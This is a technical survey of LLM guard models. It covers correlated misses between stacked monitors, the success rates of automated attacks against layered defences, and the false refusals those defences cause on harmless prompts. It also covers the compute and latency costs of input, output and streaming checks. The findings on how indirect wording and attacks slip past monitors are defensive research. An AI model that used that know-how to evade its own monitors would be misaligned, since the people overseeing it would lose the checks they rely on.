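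The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates how much an operator would gain. The same model wrote the training and test versions from the same instructions, so the guard may have learned that model's style. On the 24 other sets, recall rose by 11 points, compared with 65 here. Those sets are a better test of unfamiliar text, but recall on them counts all harmful requests, including ones that Gemma would have refused.

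### The arithmetic of shared misses

Operators often add layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two defences miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful requests, then the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, φ is zero and the rate at which both miss a request is the product of their individual miss rates. A positive φ means the two tend to miss the same requests.

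Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on a software agent's actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same ones. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation (φ) of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. When the rules were paired with a judge that missed 10.5%, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were unrelated. In this test, combining rules with a language model worked much better than combining two language models.

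Yang also found that improving one layer's score may not help the whole stack catch more. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate, which includes referrals to a human, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the added rules caught no action that had got past any group of three judges.

The formula also applies to a guard and a protected model if an answer to a harmful request counts as the model's miss. Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests and Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of them. If their misses were unrelated, about 289 requests would get past both. In fact, 326 did, which implies a φ of about 0.3. The guard and the model share no weights, so the extra overlap comes from what they respond to in the text, or from differences in how hard the requests are to recognise.

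### Stacking monitors in front of one model

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softer. A pair flagged a request if either monitor did. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. When each monitor kept its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 but had a false-positive rate of 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the improvement came from flagging more text.

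To compare the pairs fairly, Karne tightened the thresholds until each pair flagged only 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows five of the pairs, and its last column gives the number of requests each pair would have missed if its two monitors' misses were independent.

| Pair | Missed, of 344 | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 163 | 149 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 190 | 192 |
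| gpt-oss-safeguard and all-token probe | 201 | 203 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 203 | 180 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 299 | 288 |

No pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone under this rule, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores instead beat the best single monitor for only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

The pairs did poorly mostly because each monitor misses a large share of these requests by itself, and sharing the false-positive budget forces both monitors to flag fewer requests. Karne attributes the poor results to monitors missing the same prompts. That is true of 15 of the 21 pairs, but the largest overlap is only 23 requests more than unrelated misses would produce. When gpt-oss-safeguard was paired with Latent Guard or the all-token probe, the two monitors' misses were almost unrelated, yet the pair still did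 worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. These pairs are consistent with Anthropic's finding that probes and classifiers err differently, but different errors are not enough when one monitor is much weaker than the other.

### A stack of seven defences under attack

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues tested whether defences fail together under deliberate attack in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (August 2026). They added seven defences to Vicuna 7B, a weakly trained chat model, and ran an automated attack against each one for the same 100 harmful requests. The defences were Llama Guard 3, two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the request.

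In all 15 measurable pairs, the defences tended to fail on the same requests, with φ correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. The attack got past one probe on 68% of requests and past the other on 60%. If those failures were independent, it would have got past both on about 41% of requests, but it did so on 58%. The paper argued that the failures correlate because the defences all surround the same model.

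A revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, withdrew that explanation. The original attacks had shared a stream of random numbers, so attacks on two defences that had no effect could repeat the same search. The researchers reran the attacks with separate random seeds and added a control that attacked Vicuna several times with no defence. Success in one undefended run had a correlation of 0.62 with success in another. For pairs of defences that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so none was clearly above the correlation between undefended runs. On Vicuna, differences in how easily each request could draw a harmful answer accounted for about 71% of the average correlation for these pairs.

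The revised paper also measured complete systems. The harmless prompts in this table cover subjects similar to those of the harmful ones:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 74% | 8% |
| With the guard model | 3% | 26% |
| With the six other defences | 57% | 82% |
| With all seven | 2% | 83% |

Almost all of the protection here came from the guard. The difference between 2% and 3% is too small to distinguish from chance, while the six extra defences more than tripled the share of harmless prompts that the system refused. The full stack also refused 23 harmless prompts that none of the seven defences refused on its own. Two of the defences alter the prompt or the way the model responds, which can trigger new refusals. Combined false refusals can't exceed the sum of the separate ones if every defence only blocks text, but they may if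 a defence changes the prompt or the response.

The same guard's value depended heavily on how often Vicuna would have answered harmfully without it. The guard blocked 98% of the harmful requests in plain wording and 96% of those used in the attack. But Vicuna alone answered only 7% of the plain requests harmfully, so the guard could prevent at most seven harmful answers per 100 requests, compared with about 71 under the attack. A second type of attack succeeded in 22% of attempts against Vicuna alone and 19% with the guard. That comparison may understate the guard's contribution, because attacks on the guarded system started from the best prompts found against Vicuna alone and then searched further.

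A high block rate can be misleading. When the researchers moved the stack to Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more readily, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. But the probe barely changed which prompts got harmful answers (the results with and without it had a correlation of 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### How far Karne's results apply

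How much a guard adds in practice depends on how people word harmful requests, which Karne's test doesn't measure. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, while 298 were direct and 335 blunt. With Llama Guard 3 in front of Gemma, about 50% of all 647 requests would get past both if worded indirectly, 7% if worded directly and 1% if worded bluntly. With gpt-oss-safeguard as the guard instead, the shares are 23%, 7% and 1%. The choice between these guards therefore matters a great deal if many harmful requests are indirect, and very little otherwise.

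Karne counted a request as answered if Gemma complied in any of eight replies. A user who asked only once would therefore be refused more often than these figures suggest, though a persistent user could ask again.

The main results hold for a second protected model, Qwen3 32B, but less strongly for the best guard. Qwen answered 482 of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3's recall was 3.4 times as high on the requests that Qwen refused as on those it answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ratio rounded to 1.0, although the guard still missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only in a softer version. Karne switched off Gemma's reasoning mode. A model that reasons about a request first might recognise an indirect aim more often, which would leave less for the guard to catch.

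Recent models may be less sensitive to wording in some settings. An, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is Local*, gave 43 harmful tasks to three models that operate a phone's screen. Without a safety instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 31% of the indirect requests and 36% of the explicit ones. The rates were 38% and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 78% and 76% for Qwen3.7-Plus. These differences are small compared with Gemma's 28-fold difference, and they don't all go in the same direction. The tasks differ too much from Karne's to tell whether the models or the setting caused the smaller differences.

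The length of the conversation mattered more in that experiment. When the request developed over four turns, the success rate rose from 34% to 54% for Claude and from 40% to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some increase is expected, because four turns give a model more chances to comply. An and colleagues did not test a guard model, and Karne used only single English messages, so neither study shows how much a guard adds in a long conversation or in another language.

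Karne's monitors also checked only the request. An output check might do better, because a harmful answer may state openly what the request only implied. It also avoids much of the problem with overall recall, since a harmful reply exists only if the protected model has already failed to refuse. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) gives counts for 1,250 exchanges:

| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
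|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 623 | 9 |
| Harmful request | 581 | 37 |

A perfect input check would flag all 618 harmful requests and prevent 37 harmful replies, but it would miss the nine harmful replies that followed harmless requests. A perfect output check would flag only the 46 harmful replies and stop them all from reaching the user.

Real output checks can fall short of this by relying on the request instead of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a guard that checks replies as the model writes them, reports that a guard trained on ordinary data learned to judge the request and correctly classified only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies. An output check that relies on the request could miss a harmful answer to an indirect request for the same reason an input check does.

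## What does a second model cost for each request?

A guard model adds computation, memory use and waiting time to every request it checks, and most of those requests are harmless. The amount depends largely on the guard's size relative to the protected model and on how much text the guard generates before its verdict.

### Reading and writing

A language model runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are already available, so the hardware can process them in parallel. The model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second phase, called decoding, it writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again.

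A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a reply. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, and the chip must fetch all of it from memory to write each token. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, can fetch about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least about 4.8 milliseconds and a 500-token reply at least about 2.4 seconds. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 trillion operations, which the same chip could do in 16 milliseconds at its peak speed and perhaps twice that in practice.

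A guard that answers with a single token produces its verdict as soon as prefill ends, while the protected model spends most of its time generating its response after prefill. A guard can therefore be about as large as the model it protects and still add only a small delay.

Busy servers write replies for many users at once, so each fetch of the weights is used for all of those replies. This makes each reply cheaper but doesn't make it arrive any sooner.

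### The compute for one request

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token request and gets a 500-token reply, and an 8B guard checks the request first and then the whole exchange:

| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 70B protected model reads the request and replies | 1,500 | 210 trillion |
| 8B protected model reads the request and replies | 1,500 | 24 trillion |
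| 8B guard runs the input check | 1,000 | 16 trillion |
| 8B guard runs the output check | 1,500 | 24 trillion |

The two checks take 40 trillion operations, which is 19% of what the 70B model uses and 167% of what the 8B model uses. An output check alone would add 11% for the 70B model and 100% for the 8B model.

These sums leave out the guard's own instructions. If the rules and template add 500 tokens to each check, the guard's total rises to 56 trillion operations, or 27% of the 70B model's. An operator can avoid most of this extra computation by caching the part of the prompt that never changes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Uber that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. Fixed instructions and policy make up about 93% of the tokens it receives, so with caching it processes only the remaining 7% for each call.

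Cached computation can be reused only up to the first token that differs between two prompts. The instruction to judge either the user or the assistant is in the first sentence of Llama Guard's template, so the output check can't reuse the input check's computation on the request. A guard trained with this instruction at the end of its template could process each token once, which would reduce the total from 40 trillion operations to 24 trillion.

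OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. That is close to the 19% in the example, although OpenAI's system works differently.

Much smaller guards cost far less. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that use word frequencies and run on ordinary processors with fine-tuned language models. On familiar kinds of attack, the best simple classifier came within one point of a 2B model's F1 at about a fifth of the cost. On attacks from sources absent from the training data, none of the simple classifiers reached an F1 of 0.45.

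### Models with few active parameters

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The compute they need depends on their active parameters, the ones that process a given token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, this guard has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. It would need about 26 trillion operations to read the same 2,500 tokens, or 12% of the 70B model's total, even though the guard is the larger model.

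A guard can also use more compute than the model it protects. If the protected model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the guard is an ordinary 8B model, the guard uses 2.6 times as much. An operator who switches to a more efficient protected model but keeps the old guard may use more compute on checking than on answering.

Memory depends on all the parameters, active or not. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8B guard needs 16 gigabytes for its weights. That adds 11% to the 140 gigabytes a 70B model needs and doubles the requirement for an 8B model. The key-value cache adds little, about 0.2 gigabytes for a 1,500-token exchange with a guard built on Llama 3 8B, and that memory can be freed after the guard classifies the exchange. The 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fit on one 80-gigabyte H100 only because OpenAI distributes them in compressed form.

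### Measured delays

Published delays for guard models range from about 20 ms to several seconds. Uber's guard, at the fast end, runs on a 30B Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters and answers with one token. At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, its median delay was 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 ms. The slowest 1% took at least 77 ms at the lightest load and at least 104 ms at the heaviest. These figures are for one accelerator of an unnamed type and exclude network time. Since the guard checks both the request and the reply, its checks on a typical exchange would take about twice the median, or 40 to 50 ms.

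*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports times at the slow end of the range. Llama Guard averaged 1.54 seconds on ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that look alarming, and 0.96 seconds on attacks. ThinkGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 that also explains its verdicts, averaged 3.69 seconds on the first group but only 0.52 seconds on attacks, faster than Llama Guard. The length of its explanations may have varied, but the results don't settle this.

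An 8B model on an H100 should be able to process a 1,000-token prompt in a few tens of milliseconds, so most of Llama Guard's delay probably came from slower hardware, untuned software, network time or queues. Kumar and colleagues don't name the hardware or the version of Llama Guard. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guards averaged about 0.05 seconds in the same tests.

Uber designed its system around the prefill phase. It caches the fixed part of the prompt, stores each of the guard's weights in 8 bits, and rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of the total, before they reach the guard. It also runs the guard on its own servers, because models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't consistently respond within 100 ms.

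Even at Uber, the measured delay varies between tests. When Pal and colleagues compared candidate models, the one they chose had a median delay of 95 ms, roughly four times its later result. They credit the new serving design with a reduction of about 30%, so different test conditions probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the comparison of candidates, an ordinary 8B Qwen model took 170 ms and approved 85% to 93% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%. But the chosen model also let through 15% of a set of attacks, compared with 7% for the 8B model.

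Hardware can affect response time more than model size does. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that uses a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then passes the list to a simple classifier. The guard took 38 ms per request, longer than the median for Uber's 30B model, but it ran on a Tesla T4, an older and much slower chip than an H100.

### What a blocked request saves

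When the input check blocks a request, the protected model doesn't have to answer it. In the 70B example, this saves 210 trillion operations, while each input check uses 16 trillion. The check would save as much compute as it uses if it blocked about 8% of requests. With an 8B protected model, it would have to block two-thirds of them.

Few services receive that much harmful traffic. In the earlier example with one harmful request in 1,000, Granite Guardian 3.0 would flag about 37 of the 1,000. Blocking those requests would save roughly half as much compute as the input checks use, but nearly all of them would be harmless.

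A guard model makes users wait longer for a reply. Checking the input delays the first word. Unless the guard checks the reply in pieces, an output check can delay it much more, because the user can't start reading until the model has finished writing and the guard has approved the result.

An operator can hide the delay of the input check by starting the protected model at the same time and holding back its reply until the verdict arrives. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies guards for encrypted requests, tested this arrangement with 200-token replies. The guards added no delay, because each verdict was ready before the reply was. But Llama Guard occupied a second GPU, and when it shared hardware with the protected model, the system could handle only eight requests at once instead of 16. Running the two in parallel also saves less computation on blocked requests, since the protected model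 has already started processing them.

### Should a guard reason before it decides?

If the 8B guard in the example wrote 260 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its compute would rise by only 21%. But the user would wait much longer, because writing those tokens takes at least 1.2 seconds per check on an H100. Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate.

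The main case for having a guard write out its reasoning comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples, had it write the steps leading to each correct label, and trained Llama models on these explanations. They then found examples that a trained guard sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and taught it to prefer the correct answers. The 8B version had an average F1 of 84.1 out of 100 across three tasks: judging requests, judging replies and detecting refusals. Llama Guard 3 scored 63.3, and WildGuard, which doesn't write out reasoning, scored 82.0.

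GuardReasoner also reports scores for 8B guards trained without reasoning. One was trained on the same mix of datasets as the reasoning guard and scored 67.5, about 16 points below that guard after its first stage of reasoning training. Another was trained on only one of those datasets and scored 78.9, which reduces the gain from reasoning to about 4.5 points. The additional datasets made the first guard much worse at detecting refusals, perhaps because those datasets don't label refusals.

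On one H100, the 8B guard took 36 ms per query with reasoning and 14 ms without. These must be averages over large batches, since the chip could not generate 260 tokens for a single user in 36 ms. They are a reasonable guide to the cost of running the guard at scale, but they greatly understate how long a single user would wait for the guard to finish.

Unlike GuardReasoner, with which it is often grouped, ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, trained Llama Guard 3 on explanations written by larger models. The resulting model's average F1 on four test sets was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained only on labels. When they put the explanation before the verdict, accuracy on one of the test sets fell from 81.2% to 78.1%. These results support training a guard on explanations, but not making it write one before it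 decides. An operator can stop ThinkGuard after the verdict and generate the explanation only when someone needs it.

In a more controlled test, Na (2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*) trained the same 1B Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs a label but can't write. It scored 82.9, slightly above the published 1B and 3B versions of GuardReasoner. The comparison left out the 8B version, whose published score is higher.

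The two papers' results differ mostly in how well a guard performs without reasoning. GuardReasoner's 1B baseline, trained on the mixed datasets, scored 74.7, nearly seven points below Na's label-only model of the same size. Na's result suggests that better training on the labels could have closed most of the gap that GuardReasoner attributes to reasoning.

Na calculates that LeanGuard uses about a hundredth of the compute of a reasoning guard, but this assumes that the reasoning guard rereads the entire input each time it writes a token. The key-value cache makes that unnecessary. At about two operations per parameter per token, a 1.24B-parameter guard that reads 500 tokens and writes 260 uses about five times as much compute as LeanGuard. The difference in delay is probably much larger, because LeanGuard needs only one pass.

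Na argues that the reasoning merely justifies a verdict the guard has already reached. When the guard wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. That alone is weak evidence, since sound reasoning should also lead to the same answer each time. A probe of the guard's activations provides stronger evidence. It was trained to read the verdict at the end of the reasoning, but was just as confident near the start.

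How a guard is trained to reason may also matter. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, point out that standard training weights every token equally, so hundreds of reasoning tokens outweigh the one that gives the verdict. With standard training, simple reasoning lowered F1 in all nine of their tests on requests. They then gave the verdict more weight and had the guard argue for both a safe and an unsafe reading before deciding. This version beat the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine tests. However, they didn't try the new weighting without reasoning, so the weighting may explain part of the gain. Na's experiment used standard training, so it may have understated how much reasoning can help.

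For a fixed set of categories, the evidence gives an operator little reason to accept the extra delay. Na also found that at a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard had a recall of 45%, while the reasoning guard had only 10% because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Not every reasoning guard has this weakness. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard was the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate, but it was also by far the largest guard.

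Reasoning may be more useful when the rules are new or require several steps, cases that Na's tests don't cover. gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a policy it wasn't trained on, while LeanGuard would need new labelled examples. Even so, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. To limit the compute and delay its internal reasoning guard adds, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what the guard reads, and sometimes sends the reply before the guard finishes.

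## What does it cost to check a reply while it is being written?

If the system holds back a reply until a guard has checked all of it, the user waits ten seconds for 500 tokens written at 50 tokens a second. Showing the text as it is written avoids this wait, but the user may then read a harmful answer before the guard flags it. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for models that handle both text and images, notes that flagging the answer later can't undo the exposure.

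A streaming check avoids both problems by judging the reply in pieces, but it matters exactly when the system releases each piece. The system cannot take back text it has released, as *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out, so a guard can recognise a violation correctly and still fail because the user already has the words that completed it.

### The cost of rereading

The simplest streaming check sends everything written so far to an ordinary guard, over and over. Suppose a request has P tokens, the reply has R tokens, and the guard makes n evenly spaced checks, the last of them on the complete reply. The number of tokens it processes is:

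nP + R(n + 1)/2

At every check, the guard processes the whole request again and, on average, about half of the reply. For a 500-token request and a 500-token reply, checking after every token means processing 500 × 500 + 500 × 501/2 = 375,250 tokens.

The table shows how many operations an 8B guard needs. It compares each total with the 140 trillion operations that a 70B model protected by the guard needs to read the request and write the reply.

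| Method | Tokens the guard processes | Operations | Compared with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything after each token | 375,250 | 6,004 trillion | 43 times |
| Reread everything every ten tokens | 37,750 | 604 trillion | 4.3 times |
| Check each token, storing intermediate results | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 11% |
| Check the finished reply once | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 11% |

A guard that stores its intermediate results in a key-value cache processes each token once, so checking every token takes no more operations than checking the finished reply. Without a cache, the guard rereads the conversation and the partial reply at each check, so longer conversations mean more processing. With a 5,000-token conversation before a 500-token reply, checking every ten tokens would mean processing 262,750 tokens.

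Most guards can't make full use of a cache because their templates put the instruction to give a verdict after the conversation, as in Llama Guard and the standard version of Qwen3Guard. Each new word of the reply goes in before that instruction, so the guard has to process the instruction again and write a new verdict.

Suppose the closing instruction is 100 tokens long and the guard caches everything before it. Checking after every token would mean processing 51,000 tokens, which takes 5.8 times as many operations as the 70B model uses. Checking every ten tokens would reduce this to 6,000 tokens, or 69% of the 70B model's operations. Caching saves a great deal of computation, but most of the tokens processed would still come from repeating the instruction at each check.

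Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard has no closing instruction and writes nothing. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it uses a classification head, a small set of extra weights attached to the guard's last layer. If h is the list of activations at a token, the head computes:

(p_safe, p_controversial, p_unsafe) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(V × h))

V and W are matrices of learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. A parallel calculation gives the category of harm. The guard has one head for requests, applied at the last token, and another for replies, applied at every token. Checking each new token takes one pass through the guard, which reuses stored results from earlier tokens as context.

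Alibaba's researchers compared the streaming version with the standard one, which they set to reread the accumulated reply every 32 tokens. The streaming version's total time grew almost in proportion to the length of the reply, while the standard version's grew much faster. A template designed for caching would have narrowed the gap.

Even with a cache, checking each token takes more hardware time than a single check at the end, because the guard must fetch its weights from memory for every new token. An 8B guard measured on an H100 took 9.5 ms per token. At that speed, checking 500 tokens one by one takes 4.75 seconds, compared with a few tens of milliseconds to read the finished exchange. A server that handles many conversations at once can share each fetch of the weights among them, but it must keep each conversation's cache until the reply ends.

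### Checking while the model keeps writing

The user doesn't have to wait for each check if the guard works on one piece of text while the protected model writes the next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4B-parameter guard that works this way. A buffer collects tokens until a punctuation mark, and the system shows each chunk only after the guard has approved the reply up to that point. The paper calls these chunks sentences, but the software also splits at commas, so an average chunk has only about ten tokens.

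For a reply of N tokens in M chunks, with a guard that takes D seconds per check and a protected model that writes v tokens a second, they estimate the total time as:

- check after the reply: N/v + D
- stop writing during each check: N/v + M × D
- check in parallel: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

Δ is how long each check continues after the model has finished writing the next chunk, so Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v). The final D is the full time to check the last chunk, since the model has nothing left to write during that check.

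In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 ms. If the protected model writes 50 tokens a second, the reply takes 3.2 seconds and each chunk takes 0.2 seconds. Each check finishes well before the next chunk does, so Δ is zero. The last column assumes the system shows no unchecked text.

| Method | Reply complete | First words appear |
|---|---|---|
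| Check after the reply | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Stop writing during each check | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| Check in parallel | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

Parallel checking takes no longer in total than a single check at the end, and the user can start reading three seconds sooner. It slows the reply only when the protected model writes a chunk faster than the guard can check it. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in 31 ms, so the guard falls about 5 ms further behind with each one and adds roughly 0.1 seconds to a half-second reply. These estimates come from replayed replies and leave out network time and competition for hardware.

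Running the guard in parallel with the model hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. In the earlier example, with 500 tokens each way, a 4B guard that reread everything every ten tokens would use 2.2 times as many operations as the 70B model. Checking less often reduces the computation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2B guard for text and images that rereads everything at the end of each sentence. If sentences averaged 20 tokens, it would process 19,000 tokens in the same example and use 54% as many operations as the 70B model.

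ResponseGuard takes 68 ms per verdict on an RTX A6000, a workstation chip, plus 88 ms if there is an image. A 20-token sentence takes 400 ms to write at 50 tokens a second, so the guard can check one sentence before the next is finished. On the same chip, a 3B guard that reasons before its verdict takes about ten seconds. Under the formula for parallel checking, it would increase the time for a 25-sentence reply from ten seconds to more than four minutes. Its average F1 on finished replies to text and image requests was 76.6, slightly below ResponseGuard's 77.3, so the reasoning brought no gain in accuracy.

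### When the guard can't keep up

Some systems show each token immediately while the guard checks it. Whether harmful text gets through then depends on the guard's speed relative to the protected model's. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, express this as a ratio:

ρ = time per guard decision / time the protected model takes per token

If ρ, the guard's decision time divided by the model's time per token, is below 1, the guard decides before the next token is ready, so the system can stop the reply before the user sees any more of it. If ρ is above 1, the number of extra tokens that reach the user during a decision is about ρ rounded up to a whole number, minus 1. For example, if the guard takes 25 ms and the model writes a token every 10 ms, ρ is 2.5 and two extra tokens reach the user.

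The formula covers a single decision. If the guard in this example checked every token separately, it would keep falling behind, having checked only 40 tokens by the time the model had written 100. It can catch up by checking several waiting tokens in one pass. The system can also hold the text in a buffer, but the user then receives it at the guard's pace.

Kavumba and colleagues measured these ratios on H100 chips:

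| Guard | Time per decision | Ratio to Llama 3 8B | Ratio to Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1B, built on Llama 3 | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The 8B guard barely keeps up with a protected model of the same size. The ratio of its decision time to the model's time per token is 0.97 on average, so an occasional slow decision would let an extra token through. The guard keeps up much more easily with the 70B model, but that model took 99 ms per token in this test, or about ten tokens a second. Faster serving software would speed up both the guard and the protected model, and the ratio would rise if the protected model sped up more.

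If a few extra tokens reach the user before the guard stops a reply, they may do little harm, because a sentence fragment is rarely useful. But a few tokens can reveal a short secret such as a password, so a system that protects one needs to hold text back until the guard has approved it.

### Why partial replies cause false alarms

A streaming check has many chances to make a mistake, and one wrong flag is enough to stop a harmless reply, even if the guard would have approved the finished text. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 26% of harmless 300-token replies. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reduces the risk by requiring two flags in a row.

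Training makes a large difference too. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained several classifiers to judge finished replies, then used them on partial ones. They also trained streaming versions with a label for every token. These are the results for two sizes, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall on harmless replies:

| Model | Training labels | Text judged | Recall | False-positive rate |
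|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Whole reply | Whole reply | 98.3% | 1.9% |
| 1.5B | Whole reply | Partial | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| 1.5B | Each token and whole reply | Partial | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| 7B | Whole reply | Whole reply | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| 7B | Whole reply | Partial | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| 7B | Each token and whole reply | Partial | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The classifiers trained on whole replies caught slightly more harm when judging partial text, but their false-positive rates rose to between five and eleven times the original. Token-level training brought the rates back to about 2% with little loss of recall. The 7B model did worse than the 1.5B model on finished replies, which suggests its training went less well, but both sizes show the same pattern.

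The 7B classifier may have been judging the request instead of the reply. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built, 98.8% of the harmful replies and 37.5% of the harmless ones followed harmful requests. A guard that ignored the reply and flagged every harmful request would therefore have a recall of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 37.5%, very close to this classifier's results on partial text. The match could be a coincidence, and the 1.5B model's false-positive rate was much lower. But when the reply is only a few words long, the request makes up most of the guard's input.

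### Labels for unfinished text

A label for a whole reply doesn't show where the harm begins. In the dataset by Li and colleagues, only 46% of the sentences in harmful replies to harmful requests are harmful. Copying the label "harmful" to every token would teach a guard to flag many harmless sentences, including openings that could also begin a harmless reply. Kavumba and colleagues point out that words such as "I" and "The" would count as unsafe whenever they began a harmful answer.

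Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. Their streaming model also learns to judge the whole reply, and is penalised for rating a reply harmful without rating any token harmful. Without this penalty, the 7B version raised fewer false alarms (0.7%) but caught only 92.4% of harmful replies.

Alibaba's researchers looked for the point at which a reply becomes unsafe. For each token in an unsafe reply, several models wrote continuations from that point. A token marked the start of the harm if it was the first to pass two tests:

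1. The standard Qwen3Guard rated at least 85% of the completed replies unsafe or controversial.
2. A larger model judged the text so far unsafe without guessing what would follow.

They labelled everything before that token safe and gave everything from it onwards the label of the whole reply. The second test is needed because some models write harmful continuations even from a harmless opening.

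Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful a partial reply is likely to become, rather than to find the exact point where the harm starts. Four models each wrote four continuations of a partial reply, a guard scored all 16 completed replies for harm, and the average became the training target. If 12 of the 16 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard can therefore flag a reply that is about to turn harmful before any harmful text appears.

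How the scores are combined determines how cautious the guard becomes. Training on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average raised the share of harmful replies stopped in time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the false-positive rate on harmless replies to XSTest prompts from 4.5% to 6.8%. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from whole-reply labels and, during training, refines an estimate of where the harm begins.

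### How early a streaming check catches harm

With suitable training, a guard model that checks a reply as it is written is only slightly less accurate on average. The streaming versions of Qwen3Guard averaged F1 scores of 79 to 82 on English replies, about two to three points below the standard versions of the same size. Part of the loss may come from the classification head, because the streaming versions also scored up to 1.8 points lower on requests, which they read in full.

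They also flag harm quickly. In 86% of 813 unsafe replies, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Harm was harder to detect in text from reasoning models. When the output included the model's chain of thought, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The streaming models that Li and colleagues trained stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average.

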